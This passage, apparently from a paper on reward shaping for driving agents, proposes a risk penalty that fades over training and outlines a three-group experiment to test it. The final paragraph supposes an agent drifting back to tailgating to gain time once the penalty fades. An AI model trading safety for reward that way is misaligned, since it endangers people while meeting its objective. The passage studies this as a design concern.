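If a risk penalty speeds up early learning but lowers the final performance, a designer could use it only at the beginning. The simplest schedule multiplies the penalty in training step $k$ by

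$$w_k = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{k}{K}\right)$$

so that it shrinks steadily and disappears after $K$ steps. The agent then finishes its training on the plain reward. This would answer the concern of Knox and colleagues about the lasting effects of shaping.

None of the experiments above tests a penalty that fades during training. A fair test would train three groups of agents for the same number of steps, one with a permanent penalty, one with a fading penalty and one with no penalty, using several seeds in each group. If the fading penalty matched the permanent one early on and the plain reward at the end, the harm would come from keeping the penalty too long. If it still finished worse than the plain reward, the early penalty would have taught the agents behaviour that they couldn't unlearn.

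Fading out the penalty has a serious drawback for safety, though. The penalty would disappear as the agent improved and crashes became rare, which is when a crash-only signal is noisiest. An agent could slowly return to tailgating, gain a little time on every drive, and travel millions of kilometres before a crash corrected it. Potential-based shaping has a similar weakness. A designer who wants the agent to keep its distance even when nothing goes wrong needs a permanent penalty.
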